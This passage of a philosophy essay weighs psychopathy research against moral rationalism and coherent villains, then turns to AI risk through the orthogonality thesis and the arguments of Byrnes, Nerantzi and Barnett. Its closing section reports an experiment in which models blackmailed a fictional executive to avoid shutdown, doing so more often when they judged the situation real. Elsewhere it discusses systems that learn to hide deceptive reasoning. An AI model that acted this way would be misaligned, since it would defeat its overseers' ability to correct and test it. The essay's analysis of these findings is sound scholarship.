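For the second step, he draws on Joshua Greene, who compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. People use both quick reactions and slow reasoning for all sorts of questions, including moral ones. Emotions are involved just as widely. One of Damasio's patients lay awake but silent after a brain injury, and later explained that she had nothing to say because nothing mattered. Like Larsen, Sackris concludes that psychopaths, who are impulsive rather than inert, can't have emotions that weak.

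The second step is plausible, and May would accept much of it. The first step is the problem, because a general capacity can still fail in one domain, as colour-blindness shows. A weak reaction to crying faces, combined with a normal reaction to snakes, could distort judgments about hurting people without affecting most other judgments. So Sackris gives scientists a good reason to stop looking for a damaged moral region in the brain, but he doesn't show that psychopaths' moral judgment is normal.

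### Larsen and the defenders

Larsen goes further than Sackris. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he reviews research from 1980 to 2024 on common claims about psychopaths, such as that they are exceptionally dangerous, lack empathy and have abnormal brains. He finds these claims either poorly supported or false. He calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", meaning one that remains appealing although science has discredited it. He says that no scientist has ever documented a person who clearly fits all the usual descriptions, and he wants courts and prisons to stop using the diagnosis.

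Larsen has good reason to reject the picture of psychopaths as morally blind predators. But in *So, Is Psychopathy Simply a Big Juicy Nothingburger?* (The Brains Blog, 2018), he argued that if tests find no significant difference between psychopaths and other people, clinicians are wrong to think that psychopaths are abnormal. Many of those tests involved so few psychopaths that they could easily have missed a real difference. Expecting a psychopath to fit every description of psychopathy is also too demanding, since many people with depression don't have all of its symptoms.

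Defenders of the diagnosis point to its success in predicting violence and other harmful behaviour. In *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo respond to criticism by Larsen and others with 17 results from 10 meta-analyses, covering about 77,000 participants. They found a correlation of 0.284 between psychopathy and outcomes such as reoffending and aggression. Psychopathy therefore accounts for only about 8% of the variation in these outcomes, but it predicts them about as well as criminal history does, and the correlation is not far below the 0.30 to 0.40 typical of tools designed to assess risk.

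The correlation was only 0.21 when clinicians rated psychopathy, as with the PCL-R, compared with 0.335 for questionnaires. Even the lower figure may be inflated, because researchers sometimes take both the psychopathy score and the record of violence from the same files. A more serious problem is that psychopathy scores could predict violence mostly because they count past crimes. Larsen, in *False-Positives in Psychopathy Assessment*, cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Yang and colleagues that found no significant link between psychopathic personality traits and violence. Gillespie and colleagues had planned to compare Factor 1 with Factor 2 but could not, because earlier reviews reported them too inconsistently.

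Their review is good evidence that the diagnosis has some predictive value. But it doesn't help sentimentalists much, because they need to know whether callousness leads to wrongdoing, and we can't learn where morality comes from by finding that a man with a long criminal record is likely to commit more crimes.

Defenders can also accept that psychopathy isn't a separate category. Gillespie and colleagues regard it as a continuum, with similar correlates inside and outside prison. High blood pressure is also a matter of degree, and doctors can disagree about the cut-off without doubting that the condition causes strokes. Near the end of his life, Lilienfeld, a leading psychopathy researcher, raised the possibility that psychopaths simply have an extreme kind of personality and don't share one unified disorder. There is also a practical reason to keep the PCL-R. In The Brains Blog's *European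 Journal of Analytic Philosophy Symposium*, one commentator worries that a revised definition without the PCL-R's conception of psychopathy would fragment research and lose valuable information.

The comparison with blood pressure works only if a PCL-R score measures one thing. If the score combines several traits with different causes, psychopathy is more like anaemia, which can come from a poor diet, bleeding or an inherited disease. Doctors can still diagnose anaemia, but they can't infer the cause from the diagnosis, and iron tablets will help only some patients.

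### What philosophers can still use

If psychopathy is a matter of degree, philosophers can't treat psychopaths as people who lack something the rest of us have, but they can still ask whether people's moral judgments change as their concern for others weakens. Luke's study of norms and Cardinale and Marsh's experiments on threats provide evidence of roughly this kind. Such evidence is useful even if psychopathy isn't a single condition, as long as researchers measure the relevant trait instead of relying on the total psychopathy score.

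If psychopathy is a mixture of conditions, most claims about what "the psychopath" feels or understands will be false of many people with the diagnosis. This is less of a problem for arguments that need only one person, such as an externalist's argument from a single genuine amoralist. But the externalist would have to show both that this person's moral judgments were sincere and that they left him wholly unmoved, and his PCL-R score would not establish either.

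Settling the dispute between Maibom and the sentimentalists requires a different comparison. Researchers could recruit people who are callous but plan well, people who plan badly but care about others, people with both problems and people with neither. The caring people who plan badly should do worse morally than the callous people who plan well if bad practical reasoning explains moral failure, and better if missing concern explains it. Most studies of psychopaths come closer to comparing people who have both problems with people who have neither, where both theories predict the same result.

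## Whether real psychopaths show that a consistent villain is possible

A coherent villain is someone with immoral ends who makes no mistake of fact, logic or planning. Finding even one would show that a person can be thoroughly immoral without being inconsistent, and psychopaths seem the obvious candidates.

### The coherent Caligula

Philosophers usually discuss an idealised version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants other people to suffer and tortures them for fun. Gibbard (1999) introduced him in *Morality as consistency in living*, an essay on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, and Sharon Street has since discussed him extensively. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, adds that the example requires Caligula to know how much torture hurts and that others will condemn and punish him for it. He must also be imaginative enough to think of many other ways to amuse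 himself. After considering all this, he must still conclude that he has most reason to torture.

Street thinks a consistent Caligula, whose values support torture, is possible and would be right that he has reason to torture people. On her view, a person has a reason to do something if it follows from that person's own values together with the facts. Hopster illustrates this with Laura, who orders bluefin tuna. If Laura thinks nobody should eat endangered species, she is mistaken by her own standards, either because she doesn't know that bluefin tuna is endangered or because she knows and fails to make the connection. Caligula makes neither mistake. Gibbard denies that Caligula has a reason to torture anyone, however wholeheartedly his values support it. So one can accept that a coherent villain is possible without accepting that he has good reasons for what he does.

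Caligula matters most to constitutivists, who hold that being an agent at all commits one to certain norms or ends. A well-known argument for this comes from Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*. Following the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), it runs roughly like this:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
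2. They answer by appealing to descriptions under which they value themselves, such as artist, citizen or friend.
3. These descriptions can give them reasons only if they also value themselves as beings who reflect and choose. Korsgaard calls this capacity "humanity".
4. Anyone who values humanity in herself must, to be consistent, value it in other people too.

A Mafioso may take his role seriously, but he can't justify what he does on principles that everyone could share, so Korsgaard thinks he fails as a rational agent. Caligula fails for the same reason. He treats his own choices as important because a reflective being made them, but he disregards the same ability to reflect in the people he tortures.

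Critics reply to the third step that something can be a condition of value without being valuable itself. A homicide detective's work is valuable only because people commit murders, but that doesn't make murder valuable. The egoist can answer the fourth step as he answered Kennett, by saying that he values himself because he is himself and not because he is rational. A real coherent villain would show that the argument contains a mistake, even if nobody could agree on where.

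### What a real example would have to show

To prove that coherent villains are possible, a real person would need four things:

- an understanding of moral claims, since otherwise he might simply not know what he was doing to people;
- sound planning, so that his conduct served his own ends;
- stable ends that fit together and survive his own reflection;
- no regard for other people, except as a means to what he wants.

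A consistent villain would not have to be an amoralist, because he could understand morality and reject it, much as an atheist can understand a religion. So it doesn't matter much here whether psychopaths use "wrong" only in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong.

Psychopaths understand morality fairly well, since their answers to moral questions differ only slightly from other people's. But Wonderly quotes one who described how he had kidnapped a woman, repeatedly raped her and cut her throat. He then advised his interviewer that the secret of a good relationship was "caring, communication and compassion", and said he tried to practise all three. If he meant it, he didn't understand what compassion rules out, whereas Caligula would know that he was being cruel. But the man may have been mocking the interviewer, in which case he understood compassion well enough.

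Planning is more of a problem. Kennett and Steve Matthews call the petrol station robbery "not just immoral" but "stupid". They find it very implausible that psychopaths are unified rational agents, because psychopaths have short attention spans, regulate themselves poorly and have little idea of their own well-being. This is true of many people with the diagnosis. But on average psychopaths do only modestly worse than other people on learning tasks, so some must plan at least as well as an ordinary law-abiding person.

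The evidence that psychopaths have stable ends is even weaker. Besides the prisoner with four future careers, there is the man who told Hare that his mother was the most beautiful person in the world, then that he had stolen her jewellery as a child, and then that he had never really known her, calling her a "bitch". It is hard to tell what, if anything, he valued about her. However, a man can contradict himself about his mother and still be consistent about money. What he says for effect in an interview is a poor guide to what he is trying to achieve.

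Psychopaths lack regard for others to varying degrees, even though this lack looks like the easiest condition for them to meet. Some respond to suffering when researchers ask them to. A villain with a little pity would be a less convincing counterexample to Korsgaard, who could say that the villain already recognises the value of other people and acts against it.

Psychopaths also differ from Caligula in that they are seldom sadists. The philosopher Matthew Talbert describes a psychopath who counts the pleasure of having your possession as a reason to take it, and judges that the effect on you gives him no reason not to. This man is merely indifferent, but he would still be a counterexample if he met the other conditions, because Korsgaard's argument rules out indifference as well as cruelty.

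Most of the research compares group averages, which can't show whether any one man had all four features. Case studies describe individuals, but the best-known of these men became famous for recklessness or bizarre remarks, which makes them bad candidates for a consistent villain.

### Clever, callous and successful people

A coherent villain would probably fall below the PCL-R cut-off, so the relevant people are those who score high on Factor 1 and low on Factor 2. Rodriguez's study of American prisoners gives some reason to think they exist, because callousness was not reliably linked to performance on its tests. But holding back a habitual response in a laboratory is very different from living by a consistent set of ends.

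Intelligence offers another indirect test. If callous people were generally less intelligent, that would be some reason to suspect that callousness goes with bad reasoning. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* pooled 143 studies of intelligence and three "dark" traits: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The table gives the overall correlations.

| Trait | Participants | Correlation with intelligence |
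|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 34,253 | -0.075 |
| Machiavellianism | 1,901 | 0.024 |
| Narcissism | 2,634 | 0.025 |

Only the correlation for psychopathy was statistically significant, and it was very small. On this estimate, someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would have an expected IQ about two points below average. The link came mainly from Factor 2. Charm, grandiosity and manipulation seemed unrelated to intelligence.

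A second analysis in the same article pooled the individual scores of 966 people from seven studies and found a stronger correlation, -0.32. One explanation is that each study covered only a narrow range of scores, which can hide a stronger relationship. But most of the separate studies found correlations of around -0.1, so much of the larger figure could come from differences between the samples. If one study tested very psychopathic men with low scores and another tested less psychopathic men with higher ones, pooling them would produce a correlation that neither study found on its own. The author trusts the much larger meta-analysis more.

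Even a correlation of -0.32 between psychopathy and intelligence would leave many intelligent psychopaths. If both traits follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would still be more intelligent than the average person. But intelligence tests don't measure whether a person's ends are consistent. Someone can solve every puzzle in the test and still want things that he can't have together.

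"Successful" psychopaths might provide better evidence of a consistent villain. Popular accounts describe charming manipulators who become managers or politicians, and Wonderly writes that some psychopaths evade prosecution and occasionally gain wealth and power. A man who kept up a profitable fraud for 30 years would be a much better candidate than the petrol station robber.

However, research on success only weakly supports the idea that a villain can be coherent. Researchers often assume, with little evidence, that people who tend to manipulate others are good at it. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* goes further and finds no convincing evidence that people with dark traits get ahead at all, so there may be no unusual success to explain.

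It's also unclear what success means. If it means avoiding prison, a man can succeed through luck or a good lawyer. If it means a high position, researchers may be studying confident people with only a few callous traits, especially since studies outside prison mostly rely on questionnaires. Those who do well may even do so because they care about others more than a typical psychopath does. And a person can succeed without being consistent, like a chief executive who destroys his marriage for a promotion he doesn't really want, or be consistent and still fail, like a swindler who is caught in his first week.

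People high in Machiavellianism may be better to study than psychopaths, because the trait, as defined, doesn't include impulsiveness and so is closer to coherent villainy. But there is no convincing evidence that people who score high on tests of it plan carefully. They may only agree with cynical statements on a questionnaire.

Wonderly suggests asking how narcissists compare with psychopaths as practical reasoners, because narcissists seem to value themselves but not other people. Narcissists would also test Korsgaard's argument more directly, since it begins with people who value themselves, and some philosophers doubt that psychopaths do. Carl Elliott and Grant Gillett, for example, think psychopaths can't form stable patterns of behaviour as rational and social beings, and that this explains why they lack self-regard and can't care about others. Someone who doesn't value his own humanity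 isn't inconsistent in disregarding other people's. But he is a counterexample only if he still counts as an agent, and Korsgaard would deny that he does.

### If psychopaths are incoherent

Kennett and Matthews argue from psychopaths' confusion that rational amoral agents probably don't exist. They say the abilities people need to hold their lives together over time are the same ones that make people responsive to moral claims.

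But a common cause of callousness and poor planning could also explain these facts. Many white cats with blue eyes are deaf because a gene that removes pigment can also damage the inner ear, but a white cat with good hearing is still possible. Similarly, an abnormality early in development could weaken both a child's concern for others and her self-control. Most callous people might then plan badly, even though nothing about callousness requires it. Selecting people by their PCL-R scores would also exaggerate the connection.

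Gary Watson suggests a closer connection between psychopaths' imprudence and their immorality. He proposes that both arise because psychopaths can't value things in the full sense, which involves having standards for one's actions and desires and criticising oneself for falling short of them. If he is right, psychopaths can't hold themselves to moral standards because they can't hold themselves to any standards.

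This explains why someone who lacks the capacity to value would fail in both ways, but not why someone who has it must value other people. Caligula has standards, and might despise himself for a lazy or unimaginative piece of torture and resolve to do better. To rule him out, Kennett and Matthews would have to show that valuing anything leads to valuing other people, and no study of people who can't value properly could show that.

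The scarcity of coherent villains is also what Street would expect. She writes that such a figure, accurately imagined, would look like "an interesting visitor from another planet". People share most of their evolutionary history and many of their needs, so very few are likely to have values that consistently support torture. Hopster adds that the real Caligula probably wasn't coherent. He had a reputation for killing on a whim, and nothing suggests that he was well informed or reflective. By his own standards, he may have been mistaken to think he had reason to torture people.

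Korsgaard thinks a coherent villain is impossible and Street thinks he would be very unusual, so both predict that we won't find one. A failed search among psychopaths therefore can't decide between them. It would count against Street only if she had reason to expect people with such values to turn up in prison, and she doesn't.

### If some psychopaths are coherent

Zavaliy argues in *On Rational Amoralists* that philosophers have no good grounds for calling all amoral people irrational. If "irrational" means that they choose bad ways to pursue their goals, he thinks the claim is empirically false, because research shows that some of them are intelligent. If it means that they have the wrong ultimate goals, he thinks the claim is conceptually problematic. It implies that a person can have a reason to do something that none of his actual goals or values supports, and it is hard to see how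 that could be a reason for him. Zavaliy draws partly on the case of Ted Bundy, a serial murderer who gave a rather sophisticated justification of his crimes.

The empirical half of the argument relies too much on intelligence, since intelligent people can still choose bad means to their ends. Zavaliy needs evidence that some amoral people manage their lives well. Bundy's justification of his crimes isn't enough, because a clever man can invent an elaborate theory afterward that had no part in his decision to commit them.

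The conceptual half is better, but it leaves out Korsgaard's position. She says that the villain's own valuing already commits him to valuing others, not that he chooses bad means or ignores a reason unconnected with anything he values. The conflict would then be within his own point of view, so Zavaliy's complaint that such reasons are alien to the agent doesn't apply. Her claim might be false, but Zavaliy would have to answer her argument for it.

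Korsgaard can therefore accept that some psychopaths are coherent by ordinary standards. Suppose researchers found a fraudster who had cheated pensioners for 30 years, invested the money sensibly and never regretted it. She could say that he is still inconsistent, in a way his behaviour doesn't show. Similarly, mathematicians once worked successfully with assumptions about sets that turned out to contradict one another. Nobody could have discovered the contradiction by watching them calculate, but it was real, and someone eventually proved it.

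That reply is legitimate, but mathematicians accepted the contradiction because Bertrand Russell derived it. Korsgaard also has to derive the contradiction she sees in the fraudster's position, without assuming that his humanity matters for a reason that applies equally to his victims. Otherwise she is only insisting that he must be inconsistent because he is immoral. She also can't cite psychopaths' chaotic lives as evidence for her view while dismissing the fraudster's orderly life as superficial.

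The reply would be harder to make if constitutivism were partly a claim about psychology. Korsgaard says that roles like the Mafioso's cannot sustain a person's integrity when they conflict with the value of humanity. If she means that such a person will eventually be torn between his commitments or become unable to maintain them, a Mafioso who was loyal to his friends, planned decades ahead and died contented would be evidence against her claim. If she means only that his commitments can't be justified together, his contentment is irrelevant. Her argument supports the second reading, which can't be tested by looking at psychopaths.

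Other philosophers condemn the villain without calling him incoherent. James Lenman would rule out torture for fun through deliberation among people who have to live together, and he sees a Caligula as a sign of political collapse, not of a defect in one man's reflection. Dale Dorsey thinks immoral people defeat themselves because they, like the rest of humanity, understand themselves as socially productive, and their immorality undermines that understanding. Many psychopaths' lives fit that description well. But if the contented fraudster never thought of himself as socially productive and got everything he wanted, Dorsey would have to explain how he had defeated himself.

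## What psychopaths do and do not show about artificial agents

Coherent villains also matter to people who study the risks of artificial intelligence, because many of their arguments assume that a very intelligent system could have terrible goals. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The usual example is a system that is more intelligent than any human and whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

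The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't predict that anyone will build such a system. In it, "intelligence" means skill at finding means to ends, so a moral rationalist can accept it. Korsgaard could say that the paperclip maker reasons very well about means but is inconsistent because it doesn't value other agents. She would have to reject the thesis only if she thought nothing could become so good at choosing means without also coming to value others.

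A psychopath who met all the conditions for a coherent villain would prove that human-level intelligence can coexist with complete indifference to other people. No known psychopath clearly meets those conditions, but this is only weak evidence that the two can't coexist, because human beings share most of their evolutionary history, and engineers can build systems that share none of it.

### Amoral calculators

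Journalists often compare AI systems to psychopaths. In *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, the legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025) calls both "amoral calculators" and finds that they share two properties. They lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and they can reason instrumentally, which means finding suitable means to their ends.

She illustrates the first property with Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath with a long criminal record, who wrote that he knew a range of emotions only through words, reading and his imagination. A customer-service chatbot can detect anger in a customer's message and reply soothingly without ever having been angry. For the second property, she borrows an example from a standard AI textbook. If a system's only goal is to win at chess, blackmailing the opponent counts as a good move if it works.

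Nerantzi limits the comparison in several ways. There isn't enough evidence that AI systems are conscious or can feel pain, and they are autonomous only in the sense that they choose actions to reach goals somebody else has set. They also lack moral emotions for a different reason than psychopaths do, since a psychopath is sentient and could in principle feel guilt, whereas a machine that feels nothing could not. She considers only AI systems designed as rational agents, and compares them only with "subclinical" psychopaths, who score high on Factor 1 but are not especially impulsive or antisocial.

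This last restriction makes the analogy more accurate, but it leaves little evidence about the human psychopaths being compared. Blair's studies of the moral/conventional task, on which Nerantzi relies, tested hospital patients and children, not calculating professionals. She also writes that psychopaths treat every transgression as merely conventional, but the men who failed Blair's 1995 test treated conventional transgressions as moral ones. Nerantzi likens her psychopaths to *homo economicus*, the perfectly self-interested agent of economic theory, and they resemble him more than they resemble most participants in psychopathy research.

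Her argument on criminal responsibility is about consistency, so it doesn't depend on how many such people exist. Many writers say that an AI system can't be responsible for harm, partly because it has no moral emotions. If that is a good reason, it should also count in favour of excusing psychopaths. If the law is right to punish psychopaths, a lack of moral emotions can't by itself exempt machines, though they may be exempt for other reasons, such as being unable to suffer. The analogy is useful here because it makes people state their criterion for responsibility, but it doesn't predict how any machine will behave.

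### Byrnes's argument from how machines learn

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that artificial superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its ends, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. He expects this "by default", meaning unless somebody invents techniques for preventing it.

Despite the title, Byrnes doesn't infer this from sociopaths, or from a theory of what minds in general are like. He says that the "true core nature of intelligence" is above his pay grade. He thinks that AI programs differ from one another far more than people do, so the only way to predict how a system will behave is to ask how it learns. His argument goes roughly like this:

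1. A system that could run innovative companies for years, or found new sciences, would need some way of finding actions that work, because random actions would almost never succeed.
2. Only two ways of doing this work in practice. A system can search for actions that bring about an outcome it is set up to pursue, or it can imitate skilled people.
3. Imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know.
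4. So superintelligence will have to rely on searching for actions that bring about outcomes.
5. Systems that work this way are ruthless by default.

Byrnes calls the search for outcomes "consequentialism", though he doesn't mean the moral theory. The main examples are planning programs and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. He thinks such methods turn harmless-sounding objectives into dangerous ones. A system rewarded when people are happy may look for whatever makes happiness most likely, which could include forcibly drugging them. A system penalised for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught. He says researchers who worked with these methods before language models took over know from experience how readily programs exploit loopholes.

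Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn by predicting text that people wrote. Byrnes attributes nearly all their abilities to this imitation, and since most people aren't ruthless, he doesn't expect the models to be ruthless by default. But he doubts that imitation can produce open-ended discovery. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they would develop new sciences as humanity did. They would need some test of which new ideas to keep, or their mistakes would accumulate. He thinks that after enough learning from that test, they would lose whatever decency they had picked up from human writing.

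### Where human kindness comes from

People also pursue long-term outcomes, but most aren't ruthless. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes credits this to innate social drives, the most important of which he calls Approval Reward. When a woman talks to her friend Zoe, she feels good if Zoe seems pleased with her and bad if Zoe doesn't. She then has the same feelings when she only imagines what Zoe would think, so she comes to take pride in following a rule even when nobody is watching.

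According to Byrnes, rewarding a robot for following rules would not have this effect. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button each time he noticed the robot obeying a rule, the robot would learn to get noticed obeying rules. Approval Reward differs because it responds to the person's own thoughts as well as her visible behaviour. Byrnes thinks sociopaths have very little of it, and little of a similar drive that makes other people's happiness pleasant and their suffering painful.

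Byrnes is therefore close to the sentimentalists on the source of moral motivation. A funder of AI safety work told him that urges come from human nature, but that the desires people endorse on reflection come from reason. Byrnes replies that most of these desires are the ones that would impress people's friends and idols. If he is right, Kennett's "reverence for reason" may be a love of approval that no longer depends on an audience.

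But the theory is a sketch, and the brain circuit proposed to produce these feelings is hypothetical. The theory also doesn't easily explain why some autistic people stick to moral rules when the people around them disapprove. Byrnes could say that they want the approval of someone they admire, who may be imaginary, but then wanting that person's approval is hard to distinguish from wanting to be right.

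### Replies to Byrnes

The most obvious objection is that human beings can plan well enough to build a civilisation without being ruthless. Byrnes accepts that this makes a technical solution probable. He replies that evolution had to give people special drives to make them this way, that nobody knows how to write such drives into a machine, and that they might work only in a creature that grows up with a human body among other people. This is a fair answer, but it means the prediction depends on how much engineers learn before anyone builds a superintelligence, which we can't determine by studying psychopaths.

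Several commenters on the February post argue that models trained on human text absorb human norms and could keep them. One thinks it more than 50% likely that developers could give a language model a decent character and maintain it by continuing to train that character as the model learns. A model could also interpret new experience through its existing values, as people do, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes answers that open-ended learning still needs some standard of success, and that a system trained on that standard for long enough will come to prioritize it over everything else.

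His answer assumes that training for success will eventually overwhelm training for character. That would follow if developers trained character once and then stopped, but the commenter proposes that they never stop. Whether character training could keep up with training for success is an open engineering question. Imitation and the search for outcomes are also less distinct than the argument implies, since developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning on models that began by imitating people.

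Another commenter argues that pretending to be kind is harder than being kind. A man who only pretended to care about his friends would have to keep track of both his real and his pretended motives, and people are good at noticing pretence, so he would end up with fewer close friends. The commenter also argues that overseers could watch an AI system more closely than people can watch their friends, and could inspect its internal workings. Byrnes replies that a clever enough ruthless agent can copy whatever a kind one does when that serves its goals, and act differently when it doesn't. He adds that people find lying tiring mostly because they aren't sociopaths, and that developers who penalise a system for having deceptive thoughts may only teach it to hide them.

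If Byrnes is right that a ruthless system would copy kindness whenever that served its goals, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good motives, and evidence against his view would be hard to find. To his credit, he says he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained a system from scratch without imitation, using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the system didn't act like a psychopath.

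In June 2026 Byrnes wrote a more conciliatory post, *sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*. He puts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on one side. They think that without a technical breakthrough, AI development is heading directly for a scheming superintelligence that isn't even slightly nice. He puts almost everyone who works on language models on the other side. Many of them also worry about scheming, but they often expect it to result from haste, carelessness or bad actors, and they worry at least as much about other dangers, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism.

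Byrnes thinks both sides are partly right. He tells Yudkowsky and Soares that current models are nice and obedient in some situations and hostile or odd in others, which suggests that later models may become badly misaligned, but not that they will. He complains that language-model researchers expect their systems to keep learning without human help but don't explain what the systems would learn from. He has no strong opinion about whether more powerful language models would still behave decently. His confident prediction is about the superintelligence he expects to come after them, so today's chatbots are poor evidence for or against that prediction.

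### Whether callousness pays

Byrnes had already argued with Matthew Barnett about real sociopaths in December 2024, in the comments on Barnett's essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*. Barnett proposes giving AI systems rights such as owning property. He points out that a paperclip maker of roughly human ability would get more paperclips by earning money and buying them than by stealing, because stealing would risk getting it switched off. Such a system would have reason to behave well even if it cared about nobody.

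Barnett thinks people seldom plot against one another because plotting seldom works. He argues that societies punish antisocial strategies, and if some form of cheating succeeds, others copy it until the rules change. His example is students who use ChatGPT to do their schoolwork. Byrnes thinks most people never consider theft or murder because they want to fit in with those they respect. He says sociopaths do consider such things, but they start life with other handicaps, including impulsivity, thrill-seeking and an aversion to boring details. Their failures may therefore be poor evidence about callousness itself.

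Byrnes supports this with one of the two high-functioning sociopaths he has known. The man began as a laboratory technician, took more than his share of the credit for an important paper, became a professor and now runs research at a major American university. He lied constantly and recruited students with insecure visas so that they couldn't quit. But Byrnes made the diagnosis himself, and one man's career can't show that callous people usually benefit from being callous. The man was also always in debt despite a growing salary, so he doesn't seem to have managed his own life very well.

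Barnett can point out that there is no convincing evidence that people with dark traits get ahead. But he can't use the failures of imprisoned psychopaths, because they are usually impulsive as well as callous. A fair test would follow careful, patient people for decades and compare the callous ones with the rest.

Even that study would cover only callous people living among people who are not. Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people want to follow their society's norms as an end in itself, and many will punish the remaining 1% even when doing so is against their own interests. In a population of mostly sociopaths, the police officers, judges and tax inspectors would be sociopaths too. Cheaters might gain a great deal there, so Barnett's observation about human societies may not apply to a world full of AI systems that care about nobody.

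Barnett partly allows for this. He expects AI systems to behave in the near term because humans will still control the physical world and could retaliate. Later, he thinks, humans will have so little power that AI systems will have little reason to harm them. The later argument is weaker, because people often destroy things that pose no threat but are in the way. Barnett raises this problem himself, citing wild animals that die when people clear a forest. He answers that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and trade, but that helps only as long as humans have something AI systems want.

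### From people to machines

Psychopaths are a poor guide to artificial agents, partly because their deficit is incomplete. They grow up in families, learn from their own bodies what hurts, and can often respond to suffering when asked. An artificial agent with no concern for others might have none of this, so it wouldn't simply be a more extreme psychopath.

An artificial agent might also lack the wants that make psychopaths dangerous. A callous man still gets hungry and bored, and he wants money and excitement. Without those wants, he would be harmless even though he cared about no one. Ruthlessness requires a strong goal as well as a lack of concern, and we can't learn from psychopathy whether a machine will have such a goal. Byrnes tries to explain where it would come from.

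The reassuring findings about psychopaths carry over to artificial agents no better than the alarming ones. Kennett and Matthews find it reassuring that people who care about nobody else usually manage their own lives badly. Byrnes attributes sociopaths' laziness and impulsivity to chronically low physiological arousal, which leaves them bored and looking for thrills. He warns against drawing larger lessons from this pattern. Whether or not he is right about the cause, engineers have no reason to build boredom into a planning program.

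The same goes for the evidence that people need feeling to reason well. Nerantzi cites Damasio's patient Elliot to show how much emotion contributes to human decisions, but she also credits AI systems, which feel nothing, with sound instrumental reasoning. These views are consistent if feeling is only the human way of ranking options. A chess program ranks moves by calculating a score for each, and it plays better than any grandmaster. So even if Coates is right that a psychopath's lack of feeling makes him less rational, an unfeeling machine could be an excellent planner.

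Language models also differ from psychopaths in having learned from a vast record of people praising, blaming and making excuses. They are more like Prinz's Mary, alone with her books. Prinz would deny that an unfeeling model can have a moral standpoint, but May could allow it. A model's correct answers can't settle this, and neither can a psychopath's, because both have had ample opportunity to learn what other people call wrong.

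### Models that state a rule and break it

Some experiments have nevertheless produced behaviour that looks a lot like knowing right from wrong and not caring. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had 16 language models manage email for a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but sent the threat anyway. Explicitly telling the models not to use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

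In another version, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of trials where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. Byrnes would expect this of a system that had learned not to get caught. But the model may also have been continuing a story. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid being shut down, and an affair discovered just in time is the sort of thing that happens in thrillers. Language models are trained on many of them.

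A model's statement that blackmail is wrong doesn't show that it judged blackmail to be wrong, just as a psychopath's use of the word "wrong" doesn't show that he made a moral judgment. If the model did make that judgment, acting against it once wouldn't make it an amoralist, since people with ordinary consciences do the same. A coherent amoral agent also needs stable ends. To find out whether a model has any, researchers would have to check whether its choices serve the same goal in many unrelated situations. If it blackmails someone to avoid a shutdown in one story and accepts a shutdown in the next, the blackmail didn't serve a stable end.
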